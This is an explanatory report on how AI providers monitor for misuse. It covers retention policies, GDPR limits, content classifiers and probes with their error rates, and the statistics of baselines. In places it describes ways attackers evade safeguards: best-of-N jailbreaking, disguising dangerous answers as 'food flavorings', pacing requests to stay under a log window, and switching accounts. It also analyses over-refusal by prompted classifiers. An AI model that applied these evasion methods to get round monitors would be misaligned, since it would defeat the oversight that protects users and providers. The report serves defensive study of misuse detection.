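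Hijacking is the best argument for locking a whole account, because a thief who gets into someone's email can use it to take over many of their other accounts. A temporary lock protects the owner, who can lift it quickly by text message. Google's wider use of these messages is therefore a sensible change, though it won't help someone who has lost their phone or changed numbers.

The check also has to suit the kind of misuse suspected. The OpenClaw users would all have passed a verification code check, since they owned their accounts. Their traffic was overloading the service, so limiting requests from outside software would have reduced the load and let them keep using Antigravity itself. Google could evidently identify those requests, because it had measured what share of the blocked accounts' traffic they made up.

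## What providers log and keep: abuse monitoring and zero data retention

Google could probably tell from its request logs which traffic came through outside software, without reading prompts, but those logs would not show that someone was writing scam letters. To find that kind of misuse, a person or program has to examine the text. To build a baseline of what people write, the provider has to keep the text or something derived from it. Law and contracts limit how much it may keep, and OpenAI and Anthropic changed their contracts in 2026.

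### What each kind of data reveals

The table lists data roughly from least to most intrusive. A tool call is an instruction from a model to another program, such as a web browser or a database.

| Data | What it can reveal about misuse | What it can reveal about an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | Hundreds of accounts that share one card | Name, billing address, a second account under a pseudonym |
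| Network address and device | A login from abroad minutes after one from home | Rough location, workplace, travel, who lives together |
| Timing and volume | Thousands of requests in a night; accounts that start and stop together | Working hours, days of rest, a month of insomnia |
| Tool calls | An agent that scans strangers' networks or copies out a whole database | The files, websites and calendars an agent opens for its owner |
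| Topic summaries or embeddings | Many new accounts asking for nearly the same thing | An illness, a debt, a divorce |
| Full text | The scam letter itself, or the trick used to get round a safeguard | Almost anything, including facts about people who have never used the service |

The order is approximate. A payment record names its owner, while a topic summary may not, and a single tool call can contain a whole private document. Researchers have also reconstructed short passages of text from embeddings, which look anonymous because they are lists of numbers.

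A provider still has the first three kinds of data under zero data retention, and it can add information from outside sources. For example, OpenAI's European privacy policy lists security partners among the sources the company uses to prevent fraud and abuse.

### An early proposal to monitor AI customers

Almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies selling AI through an API should look for misuse in their customers' patterns of use. AI services then did narrow tasks, such as translating text or finding faces in photographs. Customers could start using one with a few clicks, without ever speaking to the provider. But providers charged by the request, so they already had records to start from.

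The team, from Cambridge University, used face recognition as its main example and suggested several indicators:

- A high rate of requests could mean that a customer is watching a whole population.
- Many faces in one image, or many different faces over time, could mean the same.
- Repeated searches for one face in pictures from different places could mean that a customer is tracking somebody.
- Certain objects could be a warning in combination with faces. A customer who looks for both placards and faces may be identifying protesters.

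A school photographer would meet the first two indicators every September, and a newspaper's picture desk could easily meet the last. Javadi and colleagues therefore treated an indicator as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. Some providers had already set crude limits of this kind. Microsoft capped the request rate of its face service, and Amazon's detected no more than 100 faces in an image, although it was unclear whether Amazon intended this to limit surveillance.

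The paper proposes anomaly detection for misuse that nobody had foreseen. A provider could compare a customer's current use with its past use, and investigate if the customer suddenly used face recognition far more or began combining it with other services. It could also compare customers with each other, on the assumption that most of them behave properly. These are the same per-user and population baselines, applied to companies instead of individuals. The paper describes a concept and reports no trial, so it gives no evidence of how often such comparisons would be right.

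The paper's legal analysis is less dated than its examples. The team expected the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, to cover much of the information a monitor would use, because network addresses, prompts and answers can all relate to an identifiable person. A customer's usage totals probably would not count as personal data. A provider that monitors its customers decides why and how to use the data, so it is likely to be the controller, which has most of the legal duties.

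The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data such as health, religion and political opinions, but a provider can't tell which prompts contain such data without processing them. Javadi and colleagues thought that explicit consent was probably the only legal basis available. But a provider would often have to process the data to find out whose consent it needed. A chatbot company can ask its own users for consent when they sign up, but it can't ask the patient whose medical letter a user pastes into a prompt. A law that required monitoring might solve this problem, because the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest if a law with suitable safeguards provides for it.

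Monitoring could also increase a provider's liability. European law protected companies that passively hosted other people's material, as long as they didn't know it was illegal. A provider that examined its customers' use might lose that protection, or learn of something illegal and have to stop it quickly, so it might prefer not to look. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 weakened this incentive, since a company that qualifies for the protection no longer loses it merely by investigating illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Whether AI model providers qualify is still debatable.

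### Minimisation, profiling and automated decisions

The GDPR doesn't forbid a provider to look for misuse. Its preamble accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, one of the legal bases for processing ordinary personal data, provided that the processing is strictly necessary. Article 5 then limits what the provider may do:

- Under purpose limitation, it must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse them for incompatible ones.
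- Under data minimisation, the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires.
- Under storage limitation, it may keep data that identify people only as long as the purpose requires.

The regulation sets no number of days, so each provider has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

Baselines usually improve with longer records. Thirty days of logs cover four weekends but leave out the previous tax season. Someone who sends the ChatGPT average of 26 messages a week would send only about 110 in that time. A short log also makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection by working slowly. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an account has sent 200 variations of one forbidden prompt. If the attacker sends five a day, a 30-day log never holds more than 150, which is too few to trigger the alarm. A 55-day log would hold 275, but the attacker could slow down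 to three a day and stay below 200.

A provider could argue that data minimisation itself supports keeping logs for longer, because logs that cover too short a period to reveal misuse aren't adequate for their purpose. To make that argument well, it would need to show how much each extra month improves detection, and explain why it needed to keep the text for all that time and not just a count.

A per-user baseline almost certainly counts as profiling, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behaviour, interests or location. Profiling is lawful if it has a legal basis. If that basis is legitimate interest, users can object, and the provider must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

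Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the provider must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Having to enter a code from a text message would hardly count as a significant effect, but losing an account that holds ten years of email might well.

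A provider can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply if an AI provider sends a misuse score to an employer, who then suspends the employee without further thought.

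Where Article 22 applies, users can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, which is difficult for providers that keep their thresholds secret. Telling a user that a sudden change of country contributed to a suspension would reveal much less than publishing the score at which suspensions begin.

### The terms of four providers

The terms below come from OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* as of February 2026, and Microsoft's privacy page for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud, as of May 2026. The Anthropic row covers only the company's most capable models.

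| Provider | What it keeps to look for abuse | For how long | Who may read it | Who can avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (API) | Prompts, answers and data derived from them, such as classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | OpenAI staff, unless the customer's arrangement rules this out | Customers that OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic (most capable models) | Prompts and answers | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | Eligible businesses, under a temporary arrangement |
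| Google (Gemini API and AI Studio) | Prompts, added context and answers | 55 days | Authorised employees, when a system has flagged the content | The policy contains no exemption |
| Microsoft (Azure) | A sample of prompts and answers, after signs of abuse | No period given | Authorised employees, with a manager's approval | Approved customers |

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI privacy page used to mention a 30-day limit on data retention. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Simon (2025) noticed that the sentence had disappeared and asked on Microsoft's forum whether the limit still applied. Singh, a Microsoft employee, replied that it did, but the May 2026 page doesn't mention the limit.

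The page describes access to customers' prompts and answers in unusual detail. Microsoft's algorithms look for recurring signs of abuse and may then select a sample for review. An AI model usually reviews the sample first, without storing it. If a person needs to review it, they retrieve individual requests by number, using a secured workstation and temporary permission. For models that run in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers are also located there.

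Under zero data retention, OpenAI's classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The company also keeps billing data, usage statistics, and images that may show child sexual abuse, so that staff can review the images. OpenAI offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which also excludes prompts and answers from the abuse logs but lets customers use features that store conversations for other reasons. The guide says both options exclude "customer content" from the logs, which may allow OpenAI to keep classifier results after the text is gone.

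On Azure, customers have to apply to Microsoft for modified monitoring. According to an answer on Microsoft's forum, they typically need to be large and have a managed contract. For approved customers, Microsoft stores no prompts for review but may still run automated checks. If these checks find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review. Microsoft warned in 2025 that detection may be less accurate without human review, but gave no figures.

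Consumers don't get these options. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. A business such as a bank can therefore get stronger data protection than a person using one of these plans, even when that person is discussing something as sensitive as their cancer.

### Tighter terms for the most capable models

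On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for what it calls covered models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The rule applied even to businesses that had zero data retention and to those that used Claude through another company's cloud. Other Claude models kept their existing terms. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company had added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models by November.

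Anthropic said it made the change because a check on single requests would miss some attacks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also become visible only across many requests. Automated systems examine the stored text, and each time a reviewer opens any of it, the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer can't alter.

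OpenAI presented itself as the alternative. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the underlying problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that risks from more capable models often don't show in a single prompt and answer.

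Private Safety Processing works in four steps:

1. OpenAI's existing classifiers check each request separately.
2. The text goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing storage on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
3. An automated system examines related requests together.
4. If it finds a possible risk, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the alert without the text, and the customer receives the full alert.

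A customer who disagrees with a decision can send OpenAI the relevant text. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives. An innocent company might have to give up some of the privacy it was paying for in order to prove that an alert was wrong.

By November 2026, OpenAI's API terms also let it withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice, under two exceptions. Under the first, it keeps their text in encrypted logs on its own servers, and staff may read it only if the law requires them to. OpenAI can use the second when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Anthropic had also tightened its terms, but by changing the default for everyone.

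Anthropic softened its rule on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets businesses keep the stored text in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this text for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention, but Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement.

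When people use a model through a cloud company, that company may also be able to read their text. AWS's *Data retention*, a guide to Amazon's Bedrock service, distinguishes between letting Amazon review stored text and letting it share that text with the model's maker. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 require only the first permission.

Google and Microsoft made no comparable change to their terms. Google did not distinguish between Gemini models in its February policy. Microsoft set no special rule for its most capable models on its May page, though it warned that preview versions might have different privacy practices.

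### The case for providers seeing less

Any text a provider stores can leak, and a court can demand it. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in The New York Times's copyright case. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no conversations of theirs to preserve. Privacy advocates also argue that people who expect a stranger to read their questions will stop asking about illnesses, legal trouble or politics. A company's promise not to look does little to prevent this, because the company can change its terms, as Anthropic did in June.

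Builders of confidential AI services want to replace the promise of zero data retention with a technical barrier. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in an isolated area of memory that even the machine's operator can't normally read. Before sending anything, the customer's device asks for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program by its digital fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches the version the customer trusts, the device encrypts the prompt so that only this program can open it. In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a service on similar principles that uses a person's data only to answer the request and does not keep it afterwards.

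This technology doesn't rule out monitoring, because a misuse detector can run inside the protected area and send out only an alert. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such designs can improve both safety and privacy. The talk also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update changes the program's fingerprint, so somebody has to check the new version before customers can trust it. During an attack, engineers may urgently need to see text that they have deliberately made unreadable. Customers also have to trust the detector's rules. A detector that reports only weapons work today could report political organising after an update, unless outsiders can inspect what changed.

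Safety teams reply that a provider can't recognise a pattern in text it has already discarded. The Next Web describes requests that look like ordinary research when read separately but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something. He saw the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic as one about where the evidence should be kept. OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert, while Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate the case itself. These were their positions in August, before Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's.

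Safety teams do need to keep some records of past use, but that doesn't show that a provider needs to keep a month of everyone's text. Most of the copying campaigns Anthropic disclosed used fraudulent accounts, which are unlikely to have had zero data retention because it requires approval. A better reason to monitor approved businesses is that someone may steal their credentials. Anthropic reports such cases and says they are hard to detect without looking for abnormal behaviour. But changes in volume, timing and network address might reveal many thieves even if the provider doesn't keep the text. Neither company has published figures showing how many more it catches by examining text.

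### Keeping less than the full text

A provider can delete its logs and keep aggregate totals by topic, hour and country. Last April's totals would show the surge in tax questions without preserving anyone's question, so they could serve as a population baseline for years. The provider can't use them to tell which account was behaving strangely, and a total for a very small group can still expose its members.

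Denning's profiles need little storage, and the provider doesn't have to keep the text of requests. For the invented account with a mean of 40 requests a day, the provider could keep only the number of days (10), the total number of requests (400) and the sum of the squared daily counts (16,160). The mean is 400 / 10 = 40, and the standard deviation is √(16,160 / 10 − 40²) = 4. The provider updates the three numbers each day and can then delete that day's record.

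The same approach works for suspicious content. A classifier could give each day 1 point if it found something suspicious and 0 if it didn't, and the provider could keep a running score that fades:

new score = 0.9 × old score + today's point

If the provider flags accounts at a score of 5, an account that starts at zero and is suspicious every day is flagged on the seventh day, when its score reaches 5.2. An account with one suspicious day a week never scores above 2. If a day is wrongly marked suspicious, its contribution to the score falls below 0.05 after 29 days. The provider could delete the text immediately and still detect persistent suspicious activity, which is a large part of why it wants a long log.

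If a provider keeps only the score and not the text, a reviewer can't check whether an alarm was justified. A score of 5.2 could belong to a poisoner or a toxicologist, and the toxicologist can't use her conversations to defend herself unless she kept her own copy. The provider also can't search old text for something it has only just learned to recognise, such as the fixed prompt in Alibaba's copying campaign. The score is still personal data, and using it to judge someone still counts as profiling.

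**Monitoring by the customer.** Alerts can go to the customer instead of the provider, as with Cloudflare's dashboard. Microsoft has offered Azure customers reports on potentially abusive users. To get them, the customer attaches a user identifier to each request, preferably one that reveals nothing sensitive. Monitoring by the customer suits a law firm whose staff may read privileged documents that outsiders may not see.

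Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that companies using Anthropic's system will have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank already has people for this, but a twelve-person firm may leave the alerts unread. The system works badly if the customer is the one misusing the service. A customer who sees only its own logs also can't tell that the same attacker is using keys stolen from fifty other companies.

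**Differential privacy.** This is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one account. A program that adds random noise to its results satisfies the limit, with a parameter ε, if the following holds for every possible set of results R and any two collections of records that differ only in one account's data:

probability of R from the first collection ≤ e^ε × probability of R from the second

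A smaller ε gives more privacy. A program can add noise from the Laplace distribution, with a scale of 1/ε, to a count of accounts before publishing it. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8. Noise of this size hardly matters if 10,000 accounts asked about tax. If one account asked how to make a nerve agent, the published count might be −2 or 4, and it would look much the same if nobody had asked.

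The formula also limits how much a detector could reveal about any one account. If accounts behave independently, no result can multiply the odds that a particular account is misusing the service by more than e^ε, or about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. A flag from the chatbot detector in the earlier base-rate example multiplied the odds by 900. Allowing that would require an ε of at least 6.8, which would leave innocent users with very little protection. The guarantee covers every account, including those that misuse the service. Publishing more results weakens it, and thirty daily counts with an ε of 0.5 each can add up to an ε of 15.

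Large groups are easier to detect. If 300 new accounts all asked for keywords about garden sheds, an analyst could notice the surge despite noise of about 3, without learning who was in it. To identify the accounts, the analyst would need to get records without that protection before the provider deleted them.

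## How much baseline knowledge the cases required

How long a provider must keep records depends on how much it needs to know about ordinary use to recognise misuse. The cases described so far differed widely in how much of this knowledge they required. The table compares them and adds content classifiers, which detect misuse without any record of the user.

| Case | Unit watched | Comparison group | History needed | Examples of misuse needed | What it caught | What it would miss |
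|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness method on Unix accounts | 100 commands | The owner's past commands, and how many other users run each one | 5,000 clean commands per user | None | 39.4% of intruder blocks | Intruders who run only common commands; owners who abuse their own access |
| Cloudflare's cost rule | One session | The account's own costs and the organisation's | Up to 30 days | None | Not published | Cheap misuse; costs spread over many sessions |
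| PRADA | One client's queries | A bell curve | About 100 queries | None | All four simulated attacks, with a strict enough threshold | Copying divided among many accounts |
| Clio | A cluster of conversations | Other conversations in the same sample | None | None, but the analyst must know the rules | A spam network; coordinated explicit role-play | A single dangerous request; a small network |
| Anthropic's copying investigations | A network of accounts | Normal use, which Anthropic did not describe | Not published | Some, to train classifiers that recognise extraction | About 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure | Laboratories that buy transcripts |
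| GTG-1002 | Claude Code activity over time | Not published | Not published | Not published | One espionage campaign, after some break-ins | Not published |
| Verified access for security work | A person or organisation | Possibly other approved professionals | None, because documents replace it | None | Not published | Applicants who lie well; thieves who use approved accounts |
| Google's November suspension | A whole account | Not published | Not published | Not published | A legitimate developer, by mistake | Not published |
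| Content classifiers | One prompt or exchange | A sample of ordinary traffic | None for the user | Many, real or artificial | Most of the attacks in tests | Misuse spread over harmless-looking requests |

A detector needs less history when it looks for something narrower. The Unix detectors had to learn how one person uses a whole computer, which took thousands of commands. PRADA only checks how much a client's images differ from one another, and can start after about a hundred of them. Clio needs no history, because it compares people who are active at the same time.

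Knowledge of misuse can partly replace knowledge of normal use. For example, once investigators had found the fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests, they needed to know less about what normal requests looked like. Content classifiers also rely on knowledge of misuse, and they are weakest against misuse that doesn't resemble their training examples.

Only the tests of content classifiers and the academic experiments on Unix commands and images included both a detection rate and a false-positive rate. For their other methods, the companies mostly published cases they had caught, so outsiders cannot rank those methods by accuracy. In nearly all of these cases, a person had to investigate after the alarm, and the deciding information often came from outside the baseline, such as a shared payment card or an employee's explanation.

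### Content classifiers and their error rates

A content classifier can work from an account's first message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers learn from artificial conversations based on a constitution, a set of written rules about what is harmful and what is acceptable.

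The system has two stages. While Claude reads a prompt and writes its answer, a probe examines Claude's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds them up. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier, adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

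final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe scores an exchange at 3 and the classifier scores it at −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75. With a threshold of 1, Claude would keep answering. The classifier sees the prompt and the answer together because attackers had learned to disguise answers, such as by having Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

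In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of all queries for refusal. Testers then made about 198,000 attempts to bypass the system and found one serious weakness. No tester found a method that produced detailed answers to all eight test questions.

The 0.05% refusal rate is an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because some of the refused queries presumably deserved refusal. If 1 query in 100,000 sought help with a weapon and the system caught them all, 10 of the 500 refusals per million queries would be correct, a precision of 2%.

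The 500 refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A probe like this one flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, so chemists and biologists are probably refused more often than other users. If the refusals were spread evenly, someone who sent 26 messages a week, the ChatGPT average, would have about an even chance of at least one refusal in a year.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original classifiers. But their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%, and an intermediate system refused 0.036%, less than the final one. The final system's clearer advantages are that it is harder to bypass and adds about 3.5% as much computation as the older design.

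Google has published a fuller set of error rates for a different kind of misuse, prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to recognise these prompts. They used either probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash or prompted models, meaning ordinary Gemini models instructed to classify the user's prompt.

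| Detector | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 26.25% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.37% | 9.74% | 32.05% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 13.51% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 16.01% | 20.85% |
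| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.50% | 11.37% | 27.41% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google program that uses a language model to write and improve other programs. Its probe had the lowest false-positive rate in the table on coding prompts, 0.1%. In the earlier ChatGPT example, which assumed the same rate, fewer than 1 flag in 100 was correct. All five detectors did worse on harmless questions about security, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. They also missed about 14% to 32% of attacks that began innocently and became malicious over several turns.

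### Setting a threshold from ordinary traffic

A provider that uses a classifier to refuse conversations has to choose a threshold score. If it is willing to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, it can score 100,000 of them, sort the scores and put the threshold just below the hundredth highest. The sample is a population baseline, though it contains very little information. It needs no names or histories, and the provider could delete the text after setting the threshold.

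Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier systems using the public WildChat conversations, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1%. On Claude's own traffic, the same systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%, so the rate on WildChat was up to almost three times the real one. Users therefore got fewer refusals than intended, but a provider whose customers were mostly chemists could have refused more than it intended.

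Ordinary traffic is also useful in training. Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used "large pools of benign inputs and outputs" to keep false positives down.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds to minimize a weighted sum of errors on a separate set of prompts. They gave false positives on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. Under these weights, lowering the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts by 0.1 percentage points is worth missing another 0.9 points of attacks, because 50 × 0.1 is more than 5 × 0.9. The weights reflect the base rate, since almost everyone who uses Gemini is innocent. They also mean that mistakenly flagging security professionals counts for little.

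This set contained 8,283 harmless prompts, including some from real users with personal details removed. A false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about eight of them, so a handful of strange prompts could noticeably move the threshold. Google's team also deliberately used different kinds of traffic at each stage, choosing thresholds with harmless prompts unrelated to coding even though the harmless prompts in the final test were all about coding. The results are therefore a fair test of what happens when use changes in this particular way after a provider has set its threshold.

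### Whether prompted language models flag too much

Instead of training a classifier, a provider could ask a general model whether each request is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, argued that this worked better than the specialised filters on sale. On their BELLS benchmark, GPT-4 recognised about 87% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NeMo, the best of the specialised filters, recognised about 80% and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

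The objection to prompted models is that they are too cautious. A model asked whether a request could cause harm can nearly always come up with a way, and users are infuriated when a service refuses innocent requests. The BELLS results give this objection some support, since the false-positive rate varied widely by model, from 0.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are old now, and the harmless prompts in a benchmark may be so plainly harmless that even an overcautious model lets them through.

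The benchmark's successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), partly reversed the earlier result. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On direct requests and answers, the best specialised filters detected as much as the best general models, with similarly low false-positive rates, and specialised filters typically ran about five times faster. General models did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the safeguards. They typically had more detections and fewer false positives on most of the jailbreak datasets.

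BELLS-O can't establish whether prompted models flag too much, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline prompts. All 300 harmless prompts in their main dataset were unambiguously so. Google's results are more useful here because they separate ordinary prompts from harmless ones that look like attacks. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 0.3% of the ordinary coding prompts, fewer than the chosen probe did, but 14.09% of the harmless security questions, about twice the probe's rate.

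The same table therefore supports both sides of the dispute. A general model can be quite accurate about most people and still flag one in seven questions from those whose honest work resembles misuse. The sample of security questions was probably small, though. The percentages fit 149 prompts, of which the model would have flagged 21 and the probe 10.

Prompted models have another drawback for a provider that knows its ordinary traffic well. The ones that Kramár and colleagues tested gave a verdict without a score, so there was no threshold to adjust. The team tried eight other instructions, with little improvement. A provider can start using such a model without a baseline, but it still needs ordinary traffic to measure how often the model is wrong. It then has only clumsy ways to correct the model.

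### How many innocent accounts a test needs

In the ChatGPT example, a flag had an even chance of being right only if the false-positive rate was about 9 in a million. A provider can show that a detector is this accurate by running it on accounts known to be legitimate and counting the flags.

Assume that the test includes n accounts, that all of them are legitimate and typical of the service's users, and that a flag on one makes a flag on another no more likely. If the true false-positive rate is f, the probability of no flags at all is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

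(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 / n

If none of n accounts triggers a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n. The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. A bound of 9 in a million therefore requires about 333,000 accounts with no false alarms (3 / 0.000009). With one false alarm, the requirement rises to about 527,000.

The published tests are much too small to show that a detector's false-positive rate is low enough. A perfect score on the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O would show only that the rate is below about 1%. A perfect score on Google's 33,132 harmless coding prompts would show that it is below 9 in 100,000, which is still ten times too high, and none of the detectors came near a perfect score. These tests also measure errors per prompt, but an account that sends hundreds of prompts has hundreds of chances to be flagged.

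Verifying the accounts would take the most time. At five minutes each, 333,000 accounts would take almost 28,000 hours, and five minutes is hardly enough to establish that a user has done nothing wrong. A provider could instead use accounts it already trusts, such as those of its own staff or of businesses it has checked. But these users are easier to recognise as innocent than a teenager with a new account and a borrowed card, and the bound applies only to accounts like those tested.

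Accounts are rarely independent. When 10,000 subscribers install the same agent, a detector will probably flag all of them or none, so they count as little more than one account. A detector could have produced no false alarms on a sample of 333,000 accounts taken before OpenClaw launched, and might then have flagged thousands of people the following month. The bound on false alarms covers only ordinary use during the test, so a provider would have to repeat at least part of the work after every major launch.

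Misusers who switch accounts can force a detector to meet a lower false-positive rate, though they don't change how often it flags innocent people. Suppose that each misuser spreads his work over ten accounts, so that 1 account in 10,000 is misusing the service, and that each of these accounts looks so ordinary that the detector catches only 1% of them. For a flag to have an even chance of being right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1 in a million, and showing that the detector meets this rate would take about 3 million clean accounts.

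### How many sessions it takes to suspect someone

A provider can also wait and let weak evidence build up. The usual way to measure such evidence is to ask how much more likely a session would be if the user were misusing the service than if the user were legitimate:

evidence in nats = ln(probability if misusing / probability if legitimate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which gives results in units called nats. One nat multiplies the odds of misuse by e, or about 2.72. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a provider can add the nats from each session. The single flag in the ChatGPT example multiplied the odds by 900, which is 6.8 nats.

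If 1 account in 100,000 is misusing the service, the odds that a given account is doing so start at 1 to 99,999. The natural logarithm of 99,999 is about 11.5. If each of a misuser's sessions adds 0.5 nats of evidence on average, independently of the others, reaching even odds takes 11.5 / 0.5 = 23 sessions. The probability of misuse is 0.15% after ten sessions, 18% after 20 and 92% after 28.

Half a nat per session is quite strong evidence. A hypothetical warning sign would provide about that much if it appeared in 60% of misusers' sessions and 16% of everyone else's. Each session with the sign adds ln(60/16) = 1.32 nats and each session without it subtracts 0.74, so the average for a misuser is 0.6 × 1.32 − 0.4 × 0.74, or about 0.5. If the sign appeared in 33% of misusers' sessions and 20% of other people's, the average would fall below 0.05 nats, and reaching even odds would take about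 250 sessions.

The provider must know the 16% as well as the 60%, so the method needs a population baseline for every sign it uses. The provider can again keep a running total instead of storing conversations. This matters for someone who has three sessions a week, because 23 sessions would take nearly eight weeks and a 30-day log would hold only about 13.

The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that legitimate users behave alike. A toxicologist whose sessions show the sign 60% of the time will also reach 11.5 nats after about 23 sessions. If there are 100 such specialists for every misuser, the probability that one of these accounts is misusing the service can't rise above about 1%, however many sessions the provider observes. To tell the two groups apart, the provider would have to find something they do differently or ask the account holders who they are.

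Drift in ordinary behaviour can also push legitimate users toward the alarm. With the values above, a legitimate user's total falls by about 0.4 nats in an average session. But if a new feature raised the share of ordinary sessions with the sign from 16% to 40% and the provider kept its old values, a typical legitimate user's total would rise by about 0.08 nats per session. It would wrongly reach even odds of misuse after about 138 sessions.

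A misuser can easily evade this method by switching accounts. If he opens a new account every ten sessions, none of his accounts gets beyond 5 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 670. A provider that can link three of the accounts through a payment card can combine their evidence to reach 15 nats. But as the pools of accounts in the copying campaigns showed, a card may belong to a reseller, in which case the provider would be combining evidence from unrelated users.

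### Misuse inside the baseline

Both calculations also assume that the provider can tell what legitimate use looks like. Its logs contain misuse that nobody has noticed, and a detector trained on them will treat some of that misuse as normal.

Undetected misuse hardly affects a baseline of all users if misuse is rare. One misuser in 100,000 changes the 16% in the last example by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The effect can be much larger in a narrower group. If a quarter of the accounts in a group were fraudulent without the provider knowing, it would measure the sign in 27% of supposedly normal sessions. A misuser's average session would then add only 0.24 nats of evidence, and reaching even odds would take about 48 sessions instead of 23. A suspicious group is a good place to look for misuse because the base rate is higher there, but it makes a poor baseline for the same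 reason.

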